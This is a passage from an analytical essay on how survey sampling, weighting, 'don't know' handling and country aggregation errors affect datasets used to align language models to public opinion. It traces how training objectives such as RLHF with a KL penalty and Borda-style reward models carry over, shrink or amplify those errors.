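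The choice of replies was a more serious limitation. Each participant compared the original group's favourite reply with two rewritten versions of it. Someone who disliked the favourite had no real alternative to choose, so the test would not show whether the criteria fail people with minority views. Hitzig and colleagues describe CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, and warn that using its scores as a training goal could amplify biased criteria.

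### Screening out people who don't follow AI

Collective constitutional AI is a method of turning public statements into rules for a model. For its main trial, in the United States, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024) recruited 1,002 adults through the survey company PureSpectrum. They call the sample representative because it matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't match it on race because the company's tools didn't track race.

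They also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. To take part, people had to select generative AI both from a list of topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and from a list of topics they had read news articles about in the past four months. Someone who had read about ChatGPT but hadn't recently discussed it with friends or family couldn't take part.

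Huang and colleagues assumed that this screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of a product is a much easier test to pass than having read about the technology and discussed it. Even if all 58% had passed, the screen would have excluded 42% of adults. If support for a statement were 20 points lower among the excluded adults than among those who passed, the sample would have overstated public support by about 8 points. If only a quarter of adults could pass, the same difference would produce a 15-point error.

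The researchers screened participants because pilots without screening drew more spam, and other attempts to explain the subject to participants hadn't solved the problem. They accepted more coverage error in exchange for less measurement error. That may have been the right choice for a first trial, but the sample is better described as "representative of people who follow AI."

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions. They cast 38,252 votes. The software then sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns and calculated a score for each statement:

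score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution, which it could reach with 85% support in both groups. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.57 and fail. The formula therefore partly protects a smaller group from being outvoted.

Multiplying the groups' agreement rates can't protect a group that the screen excluded. Suppose people who avoid AI would have formed a third group, and only half of them agreed with a statement that 90% of each existing group supported. Including them would lower the statement's score from 0.81 to 0.41, and statements that all three groups supported would then rank above it.

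Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and suggested that public participation in AI could cross party lines. But they screened for people who read and talk about AI, which weakens that evidence because such people may agree with one another more than the public does.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But on questions from American opinion polls, its answers were 2 to 3 points less similar to those of every political group. The researchers think this is because the model refused to give an opinion more often. A constitution can therefore reflect how the public wants a model to behave without making the model's answers resemble the public's opinions.

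### Better samples, missing choices

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which covers fewer countries than PRISM but has much more data from each. It contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and each country's sample is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had 3,500 annotators, or about 67 comparisons each.

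Balancing on those three traits could still leave a sample that differs greatly from the Indian public. The vaccination survey of Indian Facebook users had far too many city dwellers and college graduates even after weighting. An online rating project is likely to attract a similar group, and an even split between men and women wouldn't reveal the problem.

Zhang and colleagues also found that language models' replies vary less than people's preferences, a problem that better recruitment can't solve. In a separate study, they asked the survey company YouGov to recruit 15,000 people in the same five countries, matched on education and region as well as age and gender. Participants chose between replies to everyday prompts. The replies differed in whether they expressed traditional or religious values or secular ones, and in whether they stressed economic and physical security (called survival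 values) or individual self-expression. People's preferences differed widely in every country, but the 21 language models' English replies were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

Developers normally ask raters to choose between replies that a model has written. Suppose a user writes that they are "struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith. If all the replies are secular, a religious rater has to pick one of them, and the dataset records a preference for secular comfort. The same error occurs in surveys when a closed question leaves out an answer. Even a perfect random sample of raters would give misleading results, because no rater could choose the missing reply.

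For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues used a one-sentence instruction to have one model write four replies representing diverse values. In tests, this method raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one reply expressing survival values from 30% to 53%. These are large improvements, but 40% of sets still had no traditional reply and 47% had none expressing survival values.

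PLURAL uses existing survey answers instead of recruiting raters. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a combined file of the WVS and the European Values Study. Language models turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, including some based on the answers of people who would never join an online panel.

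The respondents never saw the replies that the dataset records as their preferences. A person's answers about family and work may not determine what advice they would want from a chatbot, so this approach reintroduces much of the specification error that rating panels avoid. The generated preferences also lose some information. A program could identify which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using the original survey answers, but only 78% of the time using the generated preferences.

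The sample has the same coverage problems as the surveys it draws on. With only 100 people per country, the standard error on an evenly divided question is 5 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues matched the 100 to the wider sample on sex, age and education, but people with the same traits still disagree, so matching removes only part of the chance error. Collecting half a million comparisons doesn't reduce these errors, because they all come from the same 2,000 people.

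Agarwal and colleagues also used an opt-in panel for evaluation, recruiting 176 people through Prolific in India, Brazil and Japan to judge whether the trained models' replies were typical of their countries. They couldn't do the same in Malaysia and Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few members there. Their automated test compared the models with national profiles from a study of more than 17,300 middle managers, who are not a representative sample of any country's population. Training on PLURAL brought models up to 27.7% closer to those profiles than strong alternatives did.

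### Anthropic's users and the American public

In late 2025 Anthropic conducted two large studies of opinion about AI, one with its own users and one with the American public. For the first, reported in *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Within a week, 80,508 people in 159 countries had taken part, in 70 languages. Nearly half were from North America or Western Europe, and about 6% were from South Asia, which has about a quarter of the world's population.

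Suppose a developer used these interviews to estimate the opinions of one billion people on a question that divides them evenly. Suppose also that the correlation between taking part and holding a particular view was 0.001. The fraction interviewed, f, is 80,508 divided by one billion, or about 0.00008. By Meng's identity,

error = 0.001 × √((1 − f)/f) × 0.5 = 0.001 × 111.4 × 0.5 = 0.056

That is an error of 5.6 percentage points, so 80,508 interviews would be about as accurate as 81 random ones. Here, a correlation of 0.001 means people on one side of the question were 25% more likely to take part than people on the other. People who like Claude enough to be interviewed by it could plausibly differ from everyone else by that much.

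The true correlation is unknown and would differ between questions. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) cautions that the study covers only people with personal accounts who chose to respond. The interviews are valuable for finding out what kinds of hopes and fears people have, which is mostly how Anthropic uses them, but they are much weaker evidence of how common those hopes and fears are.

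For the second study, Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity in each state and weighted the results to match the population. The reported margin of error is 0.6 points. The survey included people who don't use AI, so it is a better guide to the public than the interviews.

However, neither the quotas nor the weights included AI use, and AI use was closely related to people's answers. Overall, 64% were worried that AI would cause job losses:

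| Groups compared | Share worried about job loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 67% and 62% | 5 points |
| Households without and with children | 66% and 59% | 7 points |
| People who don't use AI and people who use it daily at work | 70% and 54% | 16 points |

People who join online panels probably use computers more than average, so they may use AI more too. If people who use AI daily at work replaced non-users in 10% of the sample, the 16-point gap in worry between the two groups would make the estimate of worry too low by 0.10 × 16, or 1.6 points, nearly three times the reported margin of error. With that bias, even 52,000 interviews would give a less accurate estimate than 900 random ones.

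An error of 1.6 points hardly changes the conclusion that most Americans are worried. But a study that reached only people who use AI daily at work would find 54% worried instead of 64%, an error of 10 points, even if it sampled them perfectly. Developers risk errors of this kind when they recruit people familiar with AI, and balancing their panels on age and gender won't remove those errors.

The two Anthropic studies can't be compared directly because they asked different questions. The survey showed people 20 possible harms and, for each one, counted anyone at least "somewhat worried" about it. The interviewer asked open questions, and Claude classified the answers. Only 22% of the interviewees, and about 25% of the North Americans among them, raised concerns about jobs and the economy. Some of the gap may come from the difference between Claude users and the public, but much of it probably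 comes from the format, because people agree that many things on a list worry them even if they wouldn't bring them up themselves.

Open interviews can also hide item nonresponse. Anthropic rated how much more productive AI had made each participant, but 42% gave no clear indication either way. Claude's role as interviewer may also have affected the answers, since people may be less frank about a product when it is interviewing them. One South Korean participant, describing how they had lost a friend after confiding in Claude instead, addressed the interviewer as "you", the one they had confided in.

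Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude but doesn't present them as training data, and its report on the survey doesn't mention training. Both studies are therefore better treated as possible influences on the company's decisions than as alignment targets.

### Opinions formed on the spot

People will answer survey questions they have never thought about. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse concluded that many people had no settled opinion on major issues and answered more or less at random. Preference ratings seem especially prone to this problem. Few people, for example, have a view on how a chatbot should describe universal basic income until a researcher asks them to choose among four replies.

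Random answers do more than add noise. If a share s of raters have a settled preference and the rest toss a mental coin between two replies, the recorded result is

recorded share = s × true share + (1 − s) × 50%

Suppose 70% of people with a settled preference favour reply A, but 40% of raters have no preference and split evenly between the two replies. The recorded share for A is then 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50, or 62%. A developer would see a divided public, even though people with a settled preference fairly clearly favour A.

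To estimate s, a developer could give raters the same comparison twice, some weeks apart. People with settled preferences would choose the same reply both times, and the others would match their first choice half the time by chance. If 80% of choices matched, s would be 60%. CoVal's second study brought back 685 people but showed them new combinations of replies, so it can't be used to estimate s.

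In PRISM, participants first rated how important qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity were in a chatbot. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had affected their choice of reply. The two sets of ratings were only weakly related. The preferences weren't necessarily random, since a person can value creativity in general and have no use for it in a question about tax. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the models and the task design may all have weakened the relationship. But a developer would get a different target depending on whether it trained a model on people's general principles or on their choices.

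More time might help people form a considered view. OpenAI's participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing, for example, greater freedom to write erotica against the safety of children. The company lists this as a limitation and says that future studies need to allow more context and deliberation. But deliberation would also make the participants less like the public, because most people will never discuss chatbots at such length.

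### When the respondent is a chatbot

Panel members can also use AI to write their answers. Kirk and colleagues told PRISM's participants that anyone who did so would not be paid. They then inspected 100 randomly chosen texts and judged that none were written by AI. The true rate could still be as high as 3%, even if the inspectors could recognise AI writing. The texts were from late 2023, when AI writing was easier to recognise.

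By 2025, fake survey responses had become much harder to detect. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, published that year by Dartmouth College political scientist Sean Westwood, describes an AI agent that completes online surveys in the character of an invented person. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to catch careless respondents and bots. The experiment shows that a dishonest panel member could use such an agent to pass these checks, but it doesn't measure how many do. Panel companies can also check identities and payment details outside the questionnaire.

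AI agents' answers would change a survey's average by the same arithmetic as invented interviews, but the agents might all err in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 different models favoured secular and self-expressive replies. If agents with that tendency supplied 5% of the answers and chose the secular reply 90% of the time, compared with 50% for people, they would move the result by 2 points. The error could be smaller, because an agent playing a devout villager might answer differently. But in a preference dataset, any such error would push the next model toward the values that existing models express.

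## Whose views remain once answers become training data?

A survey file usually has one row per respondent, with a weight that corrects for groups the sample over- or under-represents. A training file consists of questions and the answers a model should give. To turn survey data into training data, researchers have to decide whether to use the weights, what to do with people who said "don't know", whether to keep the full range of answers, and how to combine countries. These decisions can move the alignment target by more than 10 percentage points, even when the survey is excellent.

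### What the main datasets keep

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for much of this work. Its dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 questions from 15 of Pew Research Center's American polls, with separate results for 60 groups, such as Democrats and people over 65. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which combines 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey.

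Later datasets also supply training data. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) turned the WVS into more than 20 million examples, each pairing a description of one respondent and a question with that person's answer. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) needed only 50 WVS questions to train models for nine languages. Suh and colleagues call their American dataset SubPOP. *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 411,174 records from surveys in the United States, Europe and China.

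In this table, "not stated" means that the main description of the method doesn't mention the choice:

| Dataset or study | Survey weights | "Don't know" and refusals | Form of the answers | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues | Yes | Refusals compared separately | Full distribution | US only |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues | No, plain counts | "Don't know" is an option in the published examples | Full distribution | Each country separate |
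| WorldValuesBench, Zhao and colleagues | Not stated | Dropped | One person's answer per row | 46 equal groups in the small test set |
| CultureLLM, Li and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | One average answer | Selected countries averaged by language |
| SubPOP, Suh and colleagues | Yes | Refusal is one of the answers | Full distribution | US only |
| AlignSurvey, Lin and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | One person's answer per row | US, Europe and China pooled |
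| Liu and colleagues | No, plain counts | Not stated | Full distribution | Each country separate, plus a world average |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Yes | Dropped | Full distribution | Each country and language separate |
| *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* | Not stated | Dropped | Full distribution | US, China and Slovakia separate |

Only three of the nine clearly use weights, and two of those rely on Pew's American polls. Ignoring the weights can matter in the WVS. For example, Metro Manila's share of the Philippine interviews was 12 percentage points above its share of the population. If people there were 20 points more likely than other Filipinos to agree with a statement, an unweighted count would overstate national agreement by 0.12 × 20, or 2.4 points.

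CultureLLM loses the most information. For each language, Li and colleagues averaged everyone's answers and trained the model to give that average as the correct answer. The Arabic model is trained to "strongly agree" that men make better political leaders than women, and the English model to "disagree". The Arabic averages come from Jordan and Iraq, so Egypt, the most populous Arab country, has no influence on them. Averaging also hides disagreement. On a four-point scale, a country split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" has the same average as one split evenly between "agree" and "disagree".

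Fifty questions are too few to train on, so GPT-4 rephrased each one and swapped in synonyms, while the original answer was kept. For the WVS statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud", one of the paper's examples of equivalent wording refers to hoping to bring "vanity" to one's parents, which few people would accept as the same goal. This may be a rare slip, since fifty people who reviewed the generated questions judged that they generally kept their meaning, but when it happens, the model learns an answer to a question that no respondent was asked.

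Training on individual rows looks cruder than training on percentages, but it can preserve the distribution. If 60 of 100 people with the same description say yes, the usual training loss is

loss = −0.6 × log(p) − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to yes. The loss is smallest when p is 0.6. This works only if every row should count equally, so a researcher who leaves out the weights gets the unweighted percentage. Zhao and colleagues themselves warn developers against aligning a model to individual participants, who may not be typical of their groups, and recommend representative distributions.

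Data cleaning can also remove people. Zhao and colleagues found the same interview number on several rows and deleted all of those rows. According to the numbers in their text, this removed 1,000 of 94,728 people. Several national samples in the World Values Survey are about that size, so they may have deleted one country's entire sample.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* divides respondents from three countries into 72 groups by sex, age and education, and drops any group with fewer than 10 people. Seven of the nine groups it drops are American. A threshold is reasonable, because even with 10 people the standard error on an evenly divided question is 16 percentage points. Ten is still very low, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) evaluates only groups of at least 60. But a higher threshold removes more small groups from the evaluation,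 including those the survey had trouble reaching.

The same study uses Slovaks in place of Poles because Poland didn't take part in the latest wave of the WVS. The two countries have much in common, but Poland is more religious, and the study's only test question is how important God is in people's lives. The European Values Study surveyed Poland in the same period, so a substitute wasn't necessary.

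### When "don't know" disappears

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether the government should be allowed to monitor emails, and 400 say yes, 300 say no and 300 say "don't know". If the interviewer had asked the undecided which way they leaned, 60 would have said yes and 240 no.

| Treatment of the undecided | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as an answer | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Drop | 57% | 43% | – |
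| Ask which way they lean | 46% | 54% | – |

Dropping the undecided raises support from 46% to 57.1%, turning a minority into a majority. The formula for nonresponse bias gives the same 11.1-point increase. It multiplies the share of people who are missing (30%) by the 37.1-point difference in support between those who answered (57.1%) and those who didn't (20%).

Whether this is an error depends on why people said "don't know". Some have no opinion, and others prefer not to reveal one. If all 300 had no opinion, 57% would be correct for the people who had one, but a model trained on it would still represent the public as more decided than it is.

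Santurkar and colleagues avoid some of this problem by comparing refusals separately, so a researcher can see both how opinion divides and how many people declined to give one. The models they tested refused as little as 1 to 2% of the time. Keeping "don't know" among the options, as in GlobalOpinionQA's examples, has a different drawback, because the model chooses from a longer list than the respondents heard. WVS interviewers generally don't read that answer out, but record it when a respondent volunteers it.

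### The average country or the average person?

A developer who wants a single target for the world has to combine countries somehow. Suppose three countries have accurate surveys on the same statement:

| Country | Population | Interviews | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 3,000 | 30% |
| B | 100 million | 1,000 | 60% |
| C | 10 million | 1,000 | 90% |

Agreement is 60% if every country counts equally and 33% if every person does. If the developer pools the interviews without weighting them, it is 48%, which depends on how many interviews each national team happened to conduct.

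Equal weighting describes the average country, while population weighting describes the average person. Either can be the right choice, but equal weighting gives each resident of country C 100 times the influence of a resident of country A. The choice also determines which survey errors matter most. If the survey in A were 5 points too high, the population-weighted figure would be 4.5 points too high and the equally weighted one 1.7. The same error in C would barely affect the population-weighted figure. For a real population-weighted target, the surveys of China and India would matter far more than any others, so it would be a serious problem that older editions of the latest WVS wave have no Indian interviews.

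Liu and colleagues, who take the world average as their ideal, don't say in their main text how they combine the countries. For a small test set, Zhao and colleagues sorted people by continent, education and whether they lived in a town or the countryside, then drew five answers per question from each of 46 groups. This ensures variety, but 13% of the answers come from Oceania and 17% from Asia, which has roughly 100 times as many people. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same test set, so its results depend on the same proportions.

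The problem is smaller when the model is told which country to represent. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trains models to match each country's distribution separately. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* pools 1.6 million WVS answers but includes the respondent's country in each example. In both cases, a large sample from one country needn't change the target for another. But most people don't start a chatbot conversation by naming their country, so the model has to answer from some mixture of countries' views.

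### An opinion is not an instruction

Suppose a perfect survey finds that 60% of a country's adults think men make better political leaders than women. A teenage girl there asks a chatbot whether she should run for student council. The developer can't work out the right reply from the 60%. Someone who agrees with the general statement may still want his own daughter to be encouraged, and someone who disagrees may want chatbots to stay out of such decisions. This is specification error, which neither a larger sample nor better weights would reduce. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these surveys weren't designed to evaluate language models, so their validity for that purpose is limited.

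Researchers also disagree about which WVS questions measure values. Zhao and colleagues use 239, *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) uses 206, and Liu and colleagues use 144. Wedgwood and colleagues use 101, leaving out questions about neighbourhoods and life satisfaction because they make little sense for a chatbot. CultureLLM uses 50, including questions about how often robberies happen "in your neighborhood" and how often officials count votes fairly. Answers to these two questions partly reflect crime and election fraud, so a model trained on them could learn to treat a country's problems as its culture.

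Li and colleagues justify their approach with a psychological theory that people's attitudes are consistent with their behaviour. They tested the trained models mainly on detecting offensive language, hate speech, spam and similar content in nine languages, where the models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5. Opinions about working mothers have little to do with spotting spam, so these tests are weak evidence that the models learned the values of Arabic or Turkish speakers.

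The severity of specification error depends on the model's task. Wedgwood and colleagues compared answering a user from a given country, playing a person from that country, and predicting how such a person would answer. The survey results are an appropriate target for prediction, but they may not be for answering a user, since someone who mentions living in Egypt hasn't asked for the majority opinion there.

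The models' answers also differed between the tasks. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the survey and 1 is the largest possible gap, GPT-5.4's usual answers in English were 0.343 from the national results. The gap fell to 0.270 when the model was asked to predict a local person's answer, but was 0.336 when it was told only the user's country. A developer who used the survey as the target for both tasks would count the 0.336 as a failure, though many users might prefer those answers.

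### Does a model choose an opinion or a letter?

To compare a model with a survey, researchers usually show it a multiple-choice question and record the probability it assigns to each letter. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested this method on 43 models with 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. People divide almost evenly when asked their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The models' answers were about equally spread out on both questions.

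All the models showed a substantial bias related to the letter "A". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then presented the options in many different orders and averaged the results. The answers of models without further training in following instructions became nearly uniform, with about the same probability for every option. Such a model can still seem to share some group's values. OpinionQA's measure of similarity is

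alignment = 1 − distance between the distributions ÷ largest possible distance

where the distance is the average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to make the distributions match. Suppose a model gives each of four options 25%. A group that splits 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% would have an alignment of 0.95 with it, and a group that splits 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% would have 0.64. A researcher could conclude that the model favours the first group's views, when that group is simply more divided. The same pattern appeared in the opinion surveys that earlier studies had used.

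Santurkar et al. and Durmus et al. had both shuffled the answer options and found that their main conclusions held. This is only partly reassuring, because a model with nearly uniform answers would produce the same ranking of groups however the options were ordered. But uniform answers can't explain all the results, since one OpenAI model in the OpinionQA study typically gave a single option more than 99% of the probability.

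Newer models respond to what a question is about. Wedgwood and colleagues tested 13 combinations of country and language, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 improved most on Jordan when they had to predict local answers. A habit of picking "A" would be unlikely to produce that result. Researchers have also changed their methods. Liu and colleagues ask models to write out the percentage for each option instead of relying on letter probabilities, and Lin and colleagues shuffle the options in their training data so that a model can't learn to favour a position.

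The bigger remaining doubt is whether a chatbot's multiple-choice answers predict what it will write in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues call this an open question, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite later work in which the two didn't always match. A developer who trains a model to reproduce survey percentages should also check the advice the model gives.

### Should popular opinion be the target at all?

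Even a perfect survey can record majority views that are prejudiced or mistaken, and a vote can't settle whether a vaccine is safe. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a model that perfectly represented human opinion could also reproduce human biases, and that matching some groups could mean matching racist views. Matching everyone is impossible, since Democrats and Republicans disagree about abortion. Santurkar and colleagues therefore offer OpinionQA as a way to find groups that a model misrepresents, and advise developers not to optimise for it blindly. On this view, removing survey error could do harm, because the model would learn the public's prejudices more accurately.

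The same paper also contains the main reply, which is that a developer can't avoid choosing. Any response to a question of opinion, including a refusal, expresses some view, and that view comes from the people who wrote the training text, rated the replies or designed the model. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closest to those of liberal, educated and well-off Americans. This fits what OpenAI had published about its raters, though Santurkar and colleagues caution that the raters for its commercial models may have been different. Almost none of the raters OpenAI described were over 65, and older people were among the groups that all the models represented poorly.

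The reply shows that some people's judgement will always shape a model, but not that the majority's should. A developer can start from principles instead, as Anthropic did when it based part of its constitution for Claude on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Somebody still has to choose and interpret those principles, so the question of whose views are represented remains. A developer can also use surveys to help a model describe public opinion accurately without adopting it. If a user asks what Jordanians think about women in politics, the model needs an accurate percentage, so errors in the survey directly affect its answer.

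In its consultation on the Model Spec, OpenAI combined public opinion with principle and set aside some of the changes that participants' rankings suggested. For example, it kept its restrictions on political content tailored to particular people, despite some support for loosening them, because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A veto like this can block a bad proposal from an unrepresentative panel but can't add the proposals that people outside the panel would have made.

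## Does training pass the error on, shrink it or enlarge it?

In the invented country, a survey that reaches too few villagers finds that 52.4% of adults think divorce can be justified, when the true figure is 47.6%. A model trained on that survey could be off by 4.8 points, by much more or by almost nothing, depending on the training objective the developer chooses.

### One survey, three training objectives

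Some programs, such as Suh and colleagues', train the model to match its probabilities to the survey's percentages. If the training works perfectly, it passes the survey's error on unchanged, so the model answers yes 52.4% of the time instead of the 47.6% that accurate data would produce.

Other programs train a model to give the most common answer. A survey error then changes the model's answer only if it moves the result across 50%. Most people in the survey say that divorce can be justified, but most people in the country would say that it can't, so the 4.8-point error reverses the answer the model gives every user. If true support were 62% and the survey found 67%, training would remove the error completely, because the model would always answer yes with either figure.

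A developer can also cause this reversal after training. A model that has correctly learned the survey's 52.4% will output yes every time if the software always picks the most likely answer, a setting called greedy decoding.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to predict. Suppose raters with the same urban skew compare two replies, one saying that divorce can be justified and one saying that it can't, and 52.4% prefer the first. Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula:

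share preferring yes = exp(r_yes) / (exp(r_yes) + exp(r_no))

Here r_yes and r_no are the rewards for the two replies. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between them:

r_yes − r_no = log(0.524 / 0.476) = 0.096

If the program did nothing but maximise reward, it would choose yes every time, because even a tiny advantage is an advantage. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, make this point with a split of 51% to 49%. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the one they started with:

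objective = average reward − β × D(trained model ‖ starting model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance that Suh and colleagues minimise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Let q be the trained model's probability of saying yes and q₀ the starting model's. The objective is then

q × r_yes + (1 − q) × r_no − β × [q log(q/q₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

At the best value of q, a tiny change in q makes no difference to the objective, so the derivative is zero:

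r_yes − r_no = β × [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(q₀/(1 − q₀))]

Dividing by β and taking the exponential of both sides gives

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × exp((r_yes − r_no)/β)

With more than two answers, the result has the same form. Each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β).

If the starting model gives the two replies equal probability, q₀/(1 − q₀) is 1. Dividing the reward gap of 0.096 by a β of 0.1 gives 0.96, and exp(0.96) is about 2.61. The trained model therefore answers yes with probability 2.61/3.61, or 72%. Accurate data would reverse the sign of the gap and give 28%, so the original error of 4.8 points has grown to about 45 points.

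| β | Says yes, trained on the skewed data | Says yes, trained on accurate data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 2.4 points |
| 1 | 52.4% | 47.6% | 4.8 points |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 45.2% | 9.6 points |
| 0.1 | 72.3% | 27.7% | 44.7 points |
| 0.05 | 87.2% | 12.8% | 74.5 points |

A strong penalty shrinks the error and a weak one enlarges it. The value of β means little by itself, because only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

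A weak penalty almost eliminates the survey error on lopsided questions. If 65% of the public prefer a reply and the raters' figure is 70%, a β of 0.1 gives that reply a probability above 99.7% in both cases. But it also almost eliminates the reply that the minority prefer. A view held by 30% of raters would appear in about one reply in 4,800. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on a related kind of reward model, proves that a penalised model never gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, and presents this as protection against collapse onto a few answers. This guarantee is of little use to the minority, because a rate of one reply in 4,800 satisfies it.

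Real models don't start from an even split. If the starting model already gives the yes reply 99 times out of 100, training with a β of 0.1 raises that to 99.6% on the skewed data and lowers it to 97.4% on accurate data. The survey error makes a difference of only about 2 points, because the starting model's lean toward yes outweighs the raters' preferences. Such strong leans seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of replies from two small language models, the starting models often gave nearly all the probability to one reply in the pair, while the reward models were more evenly divided. Length may be part of the reason, since a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, which usually makes longer replies much less likely.

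Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which makes the ideal model reproduce the reward model's shares exactly. A version adapted to keep the text readable reduced the mismatch by 29% in one model and 41% in the other. In the invented country, a perfect version of this method would bring the 72% back down to 52.4%, removing the distortion that training added but leaving the survey's error.

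All these figures assume that the model can express any set of probabilities and that training reaches the optimum. Developers often stop training sooner, which leaves the model closer to its starting point. The problem gets worse if the model can't represent the ideal distribution. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a model tends to concentrate on a few answers when the penalty is weak. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the goal of maximising average reward as the source of the pressure to concentrate, which the penalty opposes but doesn't remove.

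### Why chance errors cancel and an urban tilt doesn't

Developers train a model on many questions at once, and the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose a survey asks 200 questions that each have a more liberal and a more conservative answer. With 1,200 interviews, chance moves each result by about 1.44 points in either direction. If these errors were independent, their average over the 200 questions would typically be 1.44/√200, or 0.1 points, so the model would learn some wrong answers but no general lean.

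An excess of urban respondents moves most of the answers in the same direction. If the bias is about 4.8 points on every question, averaging over more questions does not reduce it. Training cannot distinguish this bias from a real feature of the country, so the model learns it as a consistent trait.

Chance errors cancel only partly, because the same 1,200 people answer every question. If the sample happens to include a few extra liberals, they affect all 200 results. Let k be the number of questions and r the correlation between the chance errors on any two of them:

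typical average error = 1.44 × √((1 + (k − 1) × r)/k)

With an r of 0.1 and 200 questions, the remaining chance error is 0.47 points, only a tenth of the urban tilt. Adding questions could not bring it below 0.46 points, but interviewing more people would.

Errors from careless ratings cancel in a similar way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, given enough data, random errors in people's judgements don't change a reward model's ranking of replies if the errors average zero and have the same distribution for every reply. Errors that favour one kind of reply don't meet this condition. If tired raters skip to the end of long replies, for example, collecting more ratings will make the reward model more confident in a mistaken ranking.

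### How one reward model combines two groups

A reward model normally receives the replies and the raters' choices but no information about who the raters are. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". They proved that a single reward model fitted to such data ranks replies by a voting rule known as the Borda count:

Borda count of a reply = share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies

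The program adjusts each reply's score until the reply's predicted average share of wins matches its actual share, apart from a small correction that doesn't affect the order. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores must rank the replies in the same order as the Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of drawing every pair, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

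With two replies, the Borda count is just a majority vote. With three, the result can be less intuitive. Suppose a woman in the invented country asks a chatbot whether she should leave an unhappy marriage. Reply A draws on religious teaching, reply B sets out her practical options, and reply C tells her to put herself first. Rural people prefer A to B and B to C. Urban people prefer B to C and C to A. The country is 60% rural, but the panel is only 40% rural:

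| Replies on offer | Raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% rural | 60% | 40% | – |
| A and B | 40% rural | 40% | 60% | – |
| A, B and C | 60% rural | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| A, B and C | 40% rural | 40% | 80% | 30% |

When the developer offers only A and B, the skewed panel reverses the ranking. When C is included, B wins with either panel, although most of the country prefers A to B. C is nobody's favourite, but including it helps B because everyone prefers B to C, while urban people prefer C to A. With C included, A would win only if more than two-thirds of the raters were rural.

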